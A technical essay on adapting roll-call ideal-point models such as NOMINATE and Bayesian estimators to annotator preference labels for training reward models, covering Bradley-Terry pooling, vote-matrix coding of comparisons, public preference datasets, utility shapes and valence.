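# Scaling annotators like legislators: ideal-point models for preference labels in reward modelling

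## Roll-call votes, preference labels and the idea of scaling both

Ideal-point models are statistical models that use people's choices to place both the people and the options in a common space. Political scientists developed them for legislatures, where each recorded vote (a roll call) lists who voted yea and who voted nay. They use the models to estimate how far left or right each member stands relative to colleagues. Developers of large language models collect similar data when they show a person, called an annotator, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use those scores to train the language model further. Annotators disagree, much as legislators do. An ideal-point model of their labels would give each annotator and each response a position, so researchers could measure part of that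 disagreement.

### Spatial voting

The idea of an ideal point comes from the mathematical psychologist Clyde Coombs. In 1950 he proposed that people and the things they judge lie on a single line, and that each person ranks things by how close they are to his or her own position, the ideal point. A ranking in effect folds the line at that point, so that things equally far from it on opposite sides end up next to each other. Coombs used the term "unfolding" for recovering the shared line from many people's rankings.

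Theorists of voting arrived at a similar geometry. Luque and Sosa (2022), in *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies*, trace it to work by Duncan Black and Anthony Downs in the late 1950s and to formal spatial models from the mid-1960s on, which did not yet include a random component. In the spatial model, each legislator has an ideal point, and each roll call has two possible policy outcomes, one if the yeas win and one if the nays win. The outcomes are points in the same space as the ideal points, and a legislator tends to vote for the nearer one. On a single left–right line, the midpoint between the two outcomes is the cutpoint, where a legislator is equally likely to vote either way. Legislators to the left of it should mostly vote one way and those to the right the other.

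Poole and Rosenthal (1985), in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, applied this picture to US Senate roll-call votes from 1979 to 1981. Their program, NOMINATE, estimated the positions of the senators and the outcomes together. Earlier researchers had mostly computed how often pairs of legislators agreed and applied general-purpose scaling routines to the results. In the working-paper version, Poole and Rosenthal (1983) objected that these routines have no underlying model of how people choose, and that they tend to find too many dimensions once legislators make some errors. They instead modelled each individual choice, with a random term to cover misperception and idiosyncratic concerns, and described the result as an unfolding method for yes-or-no data. They also assumed sincere voting, meaning that members vote for the outcome they prefer and do not trade votes or vote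 tactically.

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, kept the geometry but changed the estimation method. Their model is mathematically equivalent to one that educational testers use to score exams, with the legislator's ideal point in place of the student's ability and the roll call in place of the exam question. It is difficult to estimate because it has so many unknowns, 1,168 for 100 senators and 534 roll calls even in one dimension. Clinton and colleagues put prior distributions on the unknowns and simulated from the posterior, which let them estimate the uncertainty in any quantity of interest. They could also keep members with very short voting records and extend the model to include, for example, pressure from party whips, the officials who hold members to the party line.

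Clinton and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional model to 444,326 individual decisions on 1,073 roll calls in the 106th US House of Representatives, and it classified 89.9% of the decisions correctly. That figure needs some caution, because the data include every roll call that was not unanimous, and on a lopsided vote, guessing that each member sides with the majority is usually right as well. Of the roll calls, 1,007 separated members along the model's single dimension. This result is harder to dismiss, because it shows that almost the whole agenda, whatever the subject of the bills, divided members along the same line.

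### Reward modelling

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate RLHF with a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The question was who the South African president is. One model's answer was Jacob Zuma. Another's was Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, with advice to check a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer, and that choice is one label.

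To get from labels to scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a reward r and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A equal A's reward minus B's. Training fits the reward function to make the observed labels as probable as possible. A later stage then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The formula also has no term for the annotator. Training pools all the labels, and the model treats any disagreement between two people on the same pair as chance.

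If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the fitted reward difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference is the same whether every annotator would choose A 60% of the time or 60 would always choose A and 40 would always choose B. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes this pooling explicit by giving each annotator a separate utility for each response, then averaging their choice probabilities before fitting a single reward. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects to compressing diverse judgements into one number in this way, at least for tasks where people disagree about what a right answer is.

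Pooling still produces a definite ranking, which can be identified using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward ranks the responses to a prompt by their Borda scores, which measure how often each is preferred to a randomly drawn alternative. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when the designers intend to stay neutral on how to weigh people's preferences.

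*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotations each. After setting aside pairs on which annotators saw only ties or slight differences, it finds that they disagreed about the better response on roughly 39% of pairs. That figure alone does not show that the disagreement has any structure, but there is better evidence of structure for political subjects. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports ratings by 7,434 people, each of whom judged four AI responses. Approval was around 0.75 when the model wrote from the rater's side of an issue and below 0.5 when it wrote from the other side. Yet on each of the 20 issues some response scored above 0.60 with both sides, so the raters were also responding to something they had in common. Participants in that study reported their own positions on the issues, whereas an ideal-point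 model would have to infer positions from the choices.

### The correspondence and its loose points

The two settings match up as follows.

| In a legislature | In preference data | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Annotator | Legislators vote often and on the record; an annotator may label few pairs and hold no settled view |
| Roll call | Compared pair | Nearly all members vote on a roll call; often only one annotator labels a pair |
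| Yea and nay outcomes | The two responses | A nay usually keeps the status quo; neither response plays that part, and one of them may simply be wrong |
| Party whip | Labelling rubric | A whip pulls one party's members; a rubric pulls all annotators the same way |

The second row causes the most trouble in practice. The House data above contain about 414 votes per roll call, whereas *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) notes that each comparison usually gets a label from at most one person. If a pair has its own cutpoint and only one label, the model can fit any label by moving the cutpoint, so the label provides no information about the annotator. Estimating positions requires either several annotators per pair, as in MultiPref or HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each), or an assumption that links different pairs.

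The third row also hides a difference. In the PRISM example, one answer named the wrong president, so annotators could prefer the other regardless of their position on any dimension. Political scientists use the term valence for quality that everyone values alike, and a model that leaves it out will attribute its effects to location.

Clinton and colleagues add a term for party pressure to the basic model, and a similar term could represent the labelling rubric. But whips drive the two parties apart, while a rubric that all annotators follow makes their labels more alike and hides whatever differences they have. A rubric would act like a whip only if different teams of annotators worked from different instructions.

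A more basic worry is that annotators may not have positions at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Legislators probably have more settled positions, since they answer to constituents for a public record. They also have parties. Luque and Sosa cite Poole's argument that a few dimensions suffice for Congress because members tend to vote on the underlying policies of the group they represent. Annotators have no such group to tie their opinions together, and there is no strong reason to expect their disagreements to fit a single dimension as well as those of the House.

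Reward modellers also want to locate items that nobody has yet judged, which students of Congress mostly don't need to do. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) contrasts elections, which have fixed voters and alternatives, with reward learning, which aims for a function that can score responses nobody has yet compared. A model for this purpose has to predict a response's location from its text, as well as estimate the positions of past responses.

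The choice model itself, however, has little that is specific to politics. Voteview's *Notes on the NOMINATE Model* (2006) simulates a psychological model in which people compare stimuli using noisy momentary impressions, with 10,000 draws for each distance, and finds it basically equivalent to NOMINATE's.

### Four annotators and four pairs

A made-up example shows the pattern that fitting the model is meant to find. Suppose responses differ only in how much detail they give, on a scale from 0 (terse) to 8 (exhaustive), and four annotators prefer levels 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each annotator labels the same four pairs of responses, with a different prompt for each pair, and always picks the response closer to their preferred level. The column headings give the levels of the two responses in each pair.

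| Annotator (position) | Pair 1 (1 or 3) | Pair 2 (3 or 5) | Pair 3 (0 or 8) | Pair 4 (5 or 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1) | terser | terser | terser | terser |
| Ben (3) | fuller | terser | terser | terser |
| Chen (5) | fuller | fuller | fuller | terser |
| Dora (7) | fuller | fuller | fuller | fuller |

An analyst who saw only the choices could still put the annotators in this order (or its mirror image) and the pairs in order of their cutpoints, which are 2, 4, 4 and 6. This order rules out some combinations of choices. For example, an annotator who chose the terser response in pair 1 and the fuller one in pair 4 would fit nowhere on the line.

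A Bradley-Terry model uses only the column totals. It gives the fuller response in pair 1 and the terser response in pair 4 a reward advantage of ln 3, about 1.10. The annotators split two against two on pairs 2 and 3, so the model scores the responses in each pair as equally good and treats the choices as coin tosses, although none of the four annotators was in doubt. It reproduces at most 10 of the 16 choices, while positions plus cutpoints reproduce all 16. This comparison favours the ideal-point model, because the example has no errors and the model has eight numbers to describe 16 choices. With real labels, the comparison would have to use choices held out from fitting.

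Pairs 2 and 3 have identical columns, although the responses in pair 2 lie close together and those in pair 3 lie at opposite ends of the scale. Poole and Rosenthal observed in the 1983 paper that when nobody errs, the data can identify cutpoints but not the locations of the alternatives. Some error is needed to estimate those locations. If dislike grows with the square of the distance, Chen's preferred response leads by 4 units in pair 2 and by 16 in pair 3. Chen will therefore err more often on pair 2, and these errors, added up over many annotators, would distinguish the two pairs.

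### How much direct work exists

Very little work appears to apply roll-call scaling to preference labels. Eight searches in October 2026, six of a preprint archive and two of the open web, found no published fit of W-NOMINATE (a later member of the NOMINATE family) or of a Bayesian roll-call estimator to annotators' labels on language-model responses. One may still exist, since so few searches can easily miss a thesis or a company's internal report.

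The closest existing work is *PAL* (2024), which restates reward modelling in ideal-point terms but learns the space from text with a neural network and uses no roll-call estimator. Other papers model annotator differences without ideal points. Low-rank reward modelling, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025 and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on, gives each annotator weights on a few shared reward functions, so annotators differ in what they weigh heavily but have no point of their own in the space. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, 2026) models each annotator's competence, so it treats a dissenter as less reliable, whereas an ideal-point model would place them elsewhere in the space. It uses Pólya-Gamma augmentation, a computational device that *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (Seo,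 Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies to roll calls in the US House, so the two literatures already share some computational methods.

Language models have also been used to scale legislators, with the model as the judge and the politicians as the items. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023) describes asking a GPT model to place US senators on an ideological scale, and reports broad agreement with DW-NOMINATE, the version of NOMINATE for comparing legislators across time.

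Few preference datasets have enough annotators labelling the same pairs, and this shortage is more likely than software to hold back a direct fit. In *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, Poole, Lewis and colleagues present their package for political choice data, which usually but not always come from legislatures, and researchers have long applied ideal-point models to courts and the United Nations.

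## Laying out comparison labels as a vote matrix

Roll-call programs take as input a vote matrix, a table with one row per legislator, one column per roll call and a yea or nay in each cell. When the rows are annotators and the columns are comparisons, most cells are empty. Before filling in the table, an analyst has to decide whether the model will treat every pair as a separate roll call or use information about a response from one pair to model the other pairs that include it.

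### Pairs as bills or responses as items

Take a prompt with four responses, A, B, C and D, which form six pairs. In a simple one-dimensional model, the log-odds of preferring A to B follow a straight line in the annotator's position:

log-odds of A over B = slope × position + intercept.

The slope is the pair's discrimination, or how sharply the choice changes with the annotator's position. When the slope is near zero and the intercept is large, almost all annotators choose the same response.

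Pair-as-bill coding gives each pair its own slope and intercept, so the six pairs need 12 parameters. NOMINATE also needs 12 in one dimension, because each roll call has two outcome points, according to Voteview's notes. Pair-as-bill coding does not account for A appearing in three of the six pairs.

Response-as-item coding gives each response a slope and an intercept, and a pair's slope and intercept are the differences between those of its two responses. Four responses have eight parameters, but adding a constant to all four slopes, or to all four intercepts, changes none of the differences, for the same reason that Liu and colleagues give for rewards. Removing these two shifts leaves six free parameters. Each prompt has its own shifts, which makes it harder to compare responses across prompts. With m responses, pair-as-bill coding has m(m − 1) free parameters and response-as-item coding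 has 2(m − 1). These are equal when m is 2, so the choice of coding only matters for prompts with three or more responses.

The coding with fewer parameters assumes that the slope of A over B plus the slope of B over C equals the slope of A over C, and that the intercepts add up in the same way. If the first two slopes are 6 and 4, the third must be 10. Annotators would break this rule if they judged each pair by whatever differed most between the two responses, such as tone in one comparison and length in the next. An analyst can test the assumption by fitting both codings and checking whether the other coding's six extra parameters improve predictions of held-out labels.

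This test needs many annotators who either judge the pairs separately or rank all the responses. It doesn't work if annotators see all the responses at once and pick a favourite. The odds of A against B are then the share who picked A divided by the share who picked B, so multiplying them by the odds of B against C always gives the odds of A against C, whatever reasons people had for their choices.

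### What the data must contain

Each row of the matrix holds one annotator's labels, so every label needs an annotator ID. Anthropic's HH data, a widely used set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, was released without these IDs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators in the dataset, or nearly 1,500 each on average, which would be an excellent record for each person if the labels could be linked to annotators.

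Each column needs labels from several annotators. The example that Poole and colleagues use for their W-NOMINATE package, the US Senate of 1967–68, has 102 members and 519 usable roll calls, and 88% of the cells contain a vote. Each roll call therefore has about 89 votes from which to estimate two parameters. Preference data have far fewer labels per column. Four annotators per pair give only four labels for the same two parameters. Response-as-item coding does not solve the problem when annotators don't overlap, because if one person has judged all four responses to a prompt, there are still six parameters to estimate from a single ranking. Predicting locations from text might solve it, because it links responses that different people saw.

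Each annotator also needs many labels, with the number depending on how much precision the analyst wants, and the labels have to overlap between annotators. Poole and colleagues warn that W-NOMINATE cannot place two groups in a common space when no members link them. A labelling company could easily create this problem by sending separate batches of prompts to separate teams. The annotators in both teams would get positions, but a 0.5 in one team would have no known relation to a 0.5 in the other.

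The table compares five public datasets. The figures for PRISM, HH and Community Alignment come from the paper by Zhang and colleagues, who released Community Alignment. The figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from *Diverging Preferences*.

| Dataset | Annotator identifiers | Annotators per comparison | Labels | Response format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Yes | 1 | 27,172 from 1,500 people; median 19 each | Up to four responses rated 1–100 in the first turn, two in later turns |
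| Community Alignment | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 233,319 from 3,603 people; median 67 each | Choose one of four |
| HH | No | 1 | 169,352 from 115 people | Choose one of two |
| MultiPref | Individual labels; check that IDs link pairs | 4 | About 40,000 on 10,000 pairs | Choose one of two or a tie; slight or significant preference |
| HelpSteer2 | Individual labels; check that IDs link pairs | 3–5 | About 12,000 pairs | Two responses, each scored 1–5 |

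PRISM includes annotator identifiers, but no two participants judged the same pair of responses, because they wrote their own prompts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports clusters of near-identical prompts, including one around "Does God exist?" with seven religious and seven irreligious participants. But the models generated new responses in each conversation, so these participants did not judge the same pairs either.

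Community Alignment is the best starting point of the five. Its overlap comes from first-turn prompts that the researchers fixed in advance, since annotators wrote all later prompts. These shared prompts account for at least 25,820 labels, about 11% of the total. Ten choices among four responses are still few for six parameters. They also can't test the adding-up rule, because annotators pick a single favourite. The other four datasets can't test it either, because PRISM and HH have only one annotator per comparison, and MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have only two responses per prompt.

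Researchers can get a much denser matrix when they control the prompts. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose among four responses to each, so the survey filled a third of the cells and collected about 5,000 choices per prompt.

### Turning labels into entries

Preference files often store each label as a chosen response followed by a rejected one. An analyst who codes "first response preferred" as a yea then gets a matrix of nothing but yeas. Each column needs one rule that applies to every annotator, such as counting a vote for the response with the lower ID as a yea.

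The side of the screen on which each response appeared is worth recording in a separate field, but it should not determine how the vote is coded. Some annotators favour the response on the left. If the display order was random, this habit mostly adds noise, and the model can estimate it with a term for screen side. If everyone saw A on the left, a shared preference for the left cannot be distinguished from A being better. Differences in how strongly annotators favour the left could also produce a separate dimension, which an analyst might mistake for a difference in taste.

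Roll-call estimators accept only two outcomes, so ties have to be coded as missing votes. The roll-call format has separate codes for members who abstained and people who were not in the chamber at the time, so a tie can be coded as an abstention and a pair the annotator never saw as non-membership. Neither adds anything to the likelihood, but using separate codes preserves the number of ties in the file. Leaving ties out of the likelihood loses information, because annotators close to a cutpoint should report more of them. If ties are common, a model with three ordered outcomes makes better use of the labels.

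Two ratings should be converted into a comparison only if the same annotator gave both, to responses from the same set. Kirk and colleagues collected ratings partly because ratings can be converted into rankings but not the reverse, though they acknowledge that ratings are less comparable between people. When they ranked models, they treated scores within five points as ties. *Diverging Preferences* counts a one-point difference in HelpSteer2 as a slight preference and a difference of two or more points as a significant one.

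With a fixed threshold for ties, someone who only uses the range from 60 to 80 on PRISM's slider will have many more ties than someone who uses the whole scale. Scaling the threshold to the spread of each annotator's scores reduces this problem. Later turns are also worth checking separately, because PRISM's two responses there come from the same model and their scores are closer together.

Converting labels to pairs also makes a dataset look bigger than it is. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, got 137,000 pairs from 45,800 turns in a balanced English subset of Community Alignment. Each turn yields three pairs, because choosing D over A, B and C does not rank A, B and C against each other. They got 57,900 pairs from 27,200 turns in PRISM, where a first turn with four ratings can produce six pairs. These pairs are not independent, since if A outscores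 B and B outscores C, A must outscore C. Treating them all as independent makes the standard errors too small. Modelling the whole choice or ranking avoids this, as does resampling whole annotators to estimate the uncertainty.

### Lopsided pairs and short records

By default, W-NOMINATE drops roll calls on which the losing side has less than 2.5% of the votes, and members who cast fewer than 20 votes. *Package {wnominate}* (Poole, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), the manual for version 1.5, lists the same values. In the Senate example, these rules removed 77 of 596 roll calls and no senators. According to the earlier paper, the cut-off is 2.5% because 1% lets in near-unanimous votes with little information about members' locations, while 10% removes votes that separate extremists from moderates.

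These numbers don't transfer well to annotators. When a pair has 40 or fewer labels, one dissenting label is at least 2.5% of the total, so the rule removes only unanimous pairs. A pair with one label is always unanimous, so W-NOMINATE would delete every column of PRISM under the default settings.

The 20-vote minimum would exclude at least half of PRISM's annotators, who made a median of 19 comparisons. Converting ratings to pairs first raises the average to about 41 per person in the version that Verhoeven and colleagues used, so many of the same people would pass without having made any more judgements. The minimum should count only separate judgements on pairs where annotators disagreed, because pairs on which everyone agreed hardly help to estimate anyone's ideal point.

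This is because, in the straight-line model, the information that one choice gives about a person's position is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that choice. That product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. For the same slope, a choice that nearly everyone makes therefore gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as one that splits people evenly. If all the annotators pick A, any modest slope fits their labels equally well as long as the intercept is large enough.

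The large intercept is still useful, however, because it usually means that A has much higher valence than B. Students of Congress can discard unanimous votes because they mainly want to know where members stand. But a reward model has to learn that correct answers beat wrong ones, and unanimous pairs are some of the best evidence of that. NOMINATE has no valence term, so the losing side of a lopsided vote must be relatively extreme, according to Voteview's notes. It would therefore place a wrong answer at the far end of the scale, as if a few annotators with extreme tastes would have liked it.

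Dropping unanimous pairs also makes the valence differences estimated from the remaining pairs too small. Suppose 90% of people would prefer A to B and four people label the pair. All four agree about 66% of the time, and the filter then removes the pair. Otherwise, at least one of the four labels goes to B, although only one person in ten would choose it.

With a Bayesian estimator, it is better to keep every pair, because the priors stop the intercepts of unanimous pairs from growing without limit. With W-NOMINATE, an analyst can estimate annotator positions from the divided pairs, then hold those positions fixed and fit slopes and intercepts to all pairs in a separate regression, also with priors.

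### How data collection removes disagreement

Even a dense matrix is of little use if its annotators have no room to disagree. *PAL* reports an example from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between AI-generated images, whose rubric was to consider how attractive each image was and how well it matched the prompt. More than one user labelled 12,487 of the training pairs, and they disagreed on only 701 of these (5.6%), compared with 39% in MultiPref and the 24% that *Diverging Preferences* finds in HelpSteer2.

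Part of this gap comes from the number of labels, because four people have more chances to disagree than two. But if labels are independent, going from two to four can at most double the share of pairs with any disagreement. Even if every Pick-a-Pic pair had only two labels, having four would raise that share to about 11% at most. The comparison can't show that the rubric alone is responsible, since the datasets also differ in annotators and medium, and people may agree more about images.

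Pick-a-Pic's validation and test sets contain 2,714 pairs with labels from several users, and none of these pairs has a disagreement. At the training set's rate, about 150 would. Neither chance nor a rubric that applied to all three sets can explain the difference, so someone probably filtered or merged the labels. Because the labels on each pair agree, no model can do better on these pairs by predicting different choices for different people.

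Selecting annotators has a similar effect. The Reddit TL;DR data, which contain preferences between summaries of posts, include the worker identifiers needed for scaling. But according to *PAL*, the researchers kept only labellers who agreed with them often enough, and a few of these people made most of the comparisons. The matrix therefore has few rows, and the people in them have positions close to the researchers'. Agreement with researchers was also a hiring criterion for ImageReward, another image dataset. The original HelpSteer2 release instead left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who wants to scale its annotators should use the individual labels that *Diverging Preferences* released. If a model fitted to such data shows that annotators barely differ, the result reflects the selection, not how much people differ in general.

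PRISM avoids both problems, since Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines about what makes a response good. Its weakness is that the responses can be too similar to separate annotators. If two responses have the same location, the slope is zero, and even annotators with very different positions have no reason to choose differently. Zhang and colleagues looked for variation along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, traditional against secular-rational values and survival against self-expression. The people they surveyed differed widely on both, but four responses sampled from a model in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

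They then tested how much the similarity matters. A GPT-4o judge relabelled PRISM's responses, always choosing the one closer to a given value, and standard training methods still could not teach a model to favour that value. With more varied responses to the same prompts, fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. The same judge labelled both sets of responses, so inconsistent annotators can't explain the failure. The test covered only two dimensions of values, and PRISM may well contain enough variation in others.

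An ideal-point model fit to PRISM could easily miss the difference between people who like short answers and people who like long ones. Kirk and colleagues instructed PRISM's models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer so that length would not confound people's preferences. That is sensible for comparing models, but length is a common source of disagreement in other datasets. In the samples that *Diverging Preferences* examined by hand, verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, more than any other cause.

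## Choosing how position turns into a choice

An ideal-point model turns an annotator's position and the locations of two responses into a probability that the annotator chooses one response over the other. Nearly all such models do this with random utility. Each response's utility to the annotator is the sum of a systematic part that depends on the response's location and a random part that covers everything else, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the observed labels.

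The analyst has to assume a distribution for the random part of utility and a shape for the systematic part. The distribution makes little difference. Clinton and colleagues note that normal errors lead to a probit model, in which the probability of choosing a response is Φ (the cumulative normal curve) of the difference between its utility and the other response's. Extreme-value errors lead to a logit model, which has the same curve as Bradley-Terry, and the two curves nearly coincide after rescaling. The shape matters much more, especially for annotators far from both responses.

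### Quadratic utility

With quadratic utility, an annotator at x gets −(x − a)² from a response at a. The lead of a over a second response at b is

−(x − a)² + (x − b)² = 2(a − b)x − (a² − b²) = 2(a − b)(x − m),

where m is the midpoint, (a + b)/2. Both squares contain x², so the subtraction removes it and leaves a straight line in x that crosses zero at the midpoint. In several dimensions the lead is 2(a − b)·(x − m), with vectors in place of numbers, and annotators who are equally likely to choose either response lie on a line or plane halfway between the two.

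If the random part has scale σ for this pair, the logit version is

log-odds of a over b = [2(a − b)/σ]·x + (‖b‖² − ‖a‖²)/σ.

This is the slope and intercept that pair-as-bill coding gives to every pair. It is also the exam-scoring model mentioned earlier, which educational testers call the two-parameter item-response model. Seo and colleagues derive it for one dimension. *Bayesian spatial voting model to characterize the legislative behavior* (Luque and Sosa, 2021) derives it for several dimensions and describes the result as a latent factor model for binary data.

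The slope alone can't separate distance from noise, because two responses one unit apart with σ = 1 have the same slope as two responses two units apart with σ = 2. Response-as-item coding avoids the problem by assuming one σ for all pairs from a prompt. The slopes then add up, since 2(a − b) + 2(b − c) = 2(a − c), and so do the intercepts. If some comparisons are harder for reasons unrelated to distance, σ varies between pairs and the slopes and intercepts no longer add up.

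The cancellation also holds when features have different weights and can interact in the distance. Xu and Davenport's *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* uses such a distance, with the example of a shoe buyer who prefers one material at $50 and another at $200. A matrix M holds the weights, so the squared distance is (x − a)ᵀM(x − a) and the lead of a over b is 2(a − b)ᵀM(x − m). One version of the method puts this lead into the Bradley-Terry formula. If the model can place the responses anywhere, a shared M adds nothing, because stretching and rotating the space has the same effect. M becomes useful when the analyst fixes the response locations in advance, for instance by using a language model's numerical representations of the text.

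### Bell-shaped utility

NOMINATE uses a different shape. In one dimension, an annotator at x gets

β exp(−½w²(x − a)²)

from a response at a. The number β sets how much location counts relative to the random part, and w sets how quickly utility falls with distance. The lead of a over b is the difference between two such curves. Nothing cancels, so the lead is not a straight line in x.

Close to the ideal point, the difference between the bell-shaped and quadratic curves hardly matters, because the exponential is approximately the quadratic 1 − ½w²d² for short distances d. With w = 1, both curves equal about 0.88 at distance 0.5. At distance 2, the bell-shaped curve has fallen to 0.14 and the quadratic to −1.

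Suppose the two responses are at 0 and 1. An annotator at 1 is at distance 1 from the first response and 0 from the second. The second response's utility is therefore higher by 1 under the quadratic model and, with β and w both 1, by 1 − exp(−½), or 0.39, under the bell-shaped model. If the annotator moves to 3, the distances become 3 and 2. The quadratic difference rises to 9 − 4 = 5, while the bell-shaped difference falls to exp(−2) − exp(−4.5), or 0.12. The table also gives logit probabilities, with β raised to 2.54 for the bell-shaped model so that the two models agree at position 1.

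| Annotator position | Quadratic lead | Chooses the response at 1 | Bell-shaped lead (β = 1) | Chooses the response at 1 (β = 2.54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.39 | 73% |
| 2 | 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 77% |
| 3 | 5 | 99% | 0.12 | 58% |
| 4 | 7 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 51% |

*The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difference with a legislator who wants no new F-22 fighters but must choose between buying 1,000 and 998. Under bell-shaped utility, the legislator is almost indifferent. Under quadratic utility, the difference of two aircraft matters a great deal, and much more than it would between 60 and 58. The gap in quadratic utility is about 17 times as large in the first choice (3,996) as in the second (236).

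When annotators dislike both responses, the bell-shaped model is more plausible for a dimension like length or tone. A person who wanted two sentences and got two essays probably doesn't care much which essay is 50 words shorter, and will choose on other grounds. Harmfulness may be different, because an annotator who wanted a refusal may care a great deal which of two dangerous responses gives more usable detail. The quadratic model, in which the preference keeps growing with distance, would then be more accurate.

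Poole and Rosenthal chose the bell shape because they thought people would be insensitive to small changes near their ideal point and to any change very far from it. The psychological model in which people compare noisy impressions leads to the same shape, which Carroll and colleagues trace to experiments on how people judge the similarity of lights or sounds. Those experimenters knew how far apart the stimuli were, but an ideal-point model also has to estimate the locations.

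To tell the two shapes apart, an analyst needs pairs in which both responses lie on the same side of some annotators. After estimating positions from other pairs, the analyst can check how often annotators at each distance choose the nearer response. This share keeps rising with distance under quadratic utility, but under bell-shaped utility it rises and then falls back towards half. A one-dimensional quadratic model cannot reproduce that fall with any slope and intercept, so a clear fall would count against the model, although a second dimension could also cause it. Ties offer another test, because annotators far from both responses should report more ties under bell-shaped utility and fewer under quadratic utility.

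Carroll and colleagues made this comparison formally on roll calls. They wrote the bell-shaped curve as an infinite series that begins with the quadratic, and multiplied all the later terms by an unknown α between 0 and 1, so that 0 gives quadratic utility and 1 gives the bell-shaped curve. In simulated votes by 100 legislators on 500 roll calls, they estimated α at 0.05 when the true utility was quadratic and 0.99 when it was bell-shaped. The estimate was 0.996 for the US Senate of 2005–07, even though the search started from 0, and above 0.98 for the European Parliament, the French Fourth Republic and the California legislature. A missed second dimension is unlikely to explain these high estimates, since votes simulated from a two-dimensional quadratic model gave an estimate of 0.04.

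This is good evidence that the bell fits legislators better than the quadratic, though a third shape might fit better still. The comparison needed a lot of data. For the fifth Senate, with 43 members and 194 bills, the estimate was 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.17, which is too imprecise to help much in choosing between the two shapes. Nine Supreme Court justices voting on 213 cases were also too few, but 31 justices and 4,333 decisions were enough. Preference datasets with four labels per pair are unlikely to distinguish the shapes any better than these small groups did. The survey by Zhang and colleagues, with about 5,000 choices per prompt, may be large enough to try.

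The shape of the utility function had little effect on the estimated positions. Positions from the quadratic model correlated at 0.950 with those from the mixture, compared with 0.958 for the bell-shaped model. A researcher who only wants to estimate people's positions can therefore use either. The choice matters more in reward modelling, because the utility function supplies the scores.

### Adding valence

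Neither model so far allows one response to be simply better than another. Kendall and Matsusaka (2025) develop a way to test whether voters consider a common good in addition to their own positions. For responses, the equivalent is valence, which enters the model as a number v added to a response's utility for every annotator. With quadratic utility, a response at y then gives

v − ‖x − y‖² = (v − ‖y‖²) + 2x·y − ‖x‖².

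The last term is the same for every response that an annotator sees, so it never affects a choice. Dropping it, and writing c_y for v − ‖y‖² and λ_y for 2y, leaves

reward = c_y + x·λ_y.

This is a linear factor model. Each response has a part c_y that all annotators value alike, and loadings λ_y that determine how its reward changes with the annotator's position. Conversely, for any c and λ, a response with location λ/2 and valence c + ‖λ‖²/4 has the same rewards. Without valence, the location determines both c and λ, so c must equal −‖λ‖²/4.

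Response-as-item coding gives each response an intercept and a slope, which in one dimension are c and λ, so this coding already includes free valence. If all responses have the same loadings, x·λ cancels out of every comparison and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

An earlier method by Heckman and Snyder combines quadratic utility with uniformly distributed errors. This makes the probability a linear function, so ordinary factor analysis can fit the model. Clinton and colleagues note that this takes little computation, and that both NOMINATE and their own estimator take starting values from factor analysis.

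With valence, a model can fit near-unanimous choices without placing responses at extreme locations. Suppose the response at 0 is correct, the response at 1 is wrong, and the correct one has 10 more units of valence. An annotator at x chooses the correct response with log-odds 10 − (2x − 1), or 11 − 2x, so the cutpoint moves from 0.5 to 5.5. If all annotators lie between −3 and 3, each chooses the correct response at least 99% of the time, although the two responses are only one unit apart. A quadratic model without valence would have to place the wrong response at 11 to get the same cutpoint.

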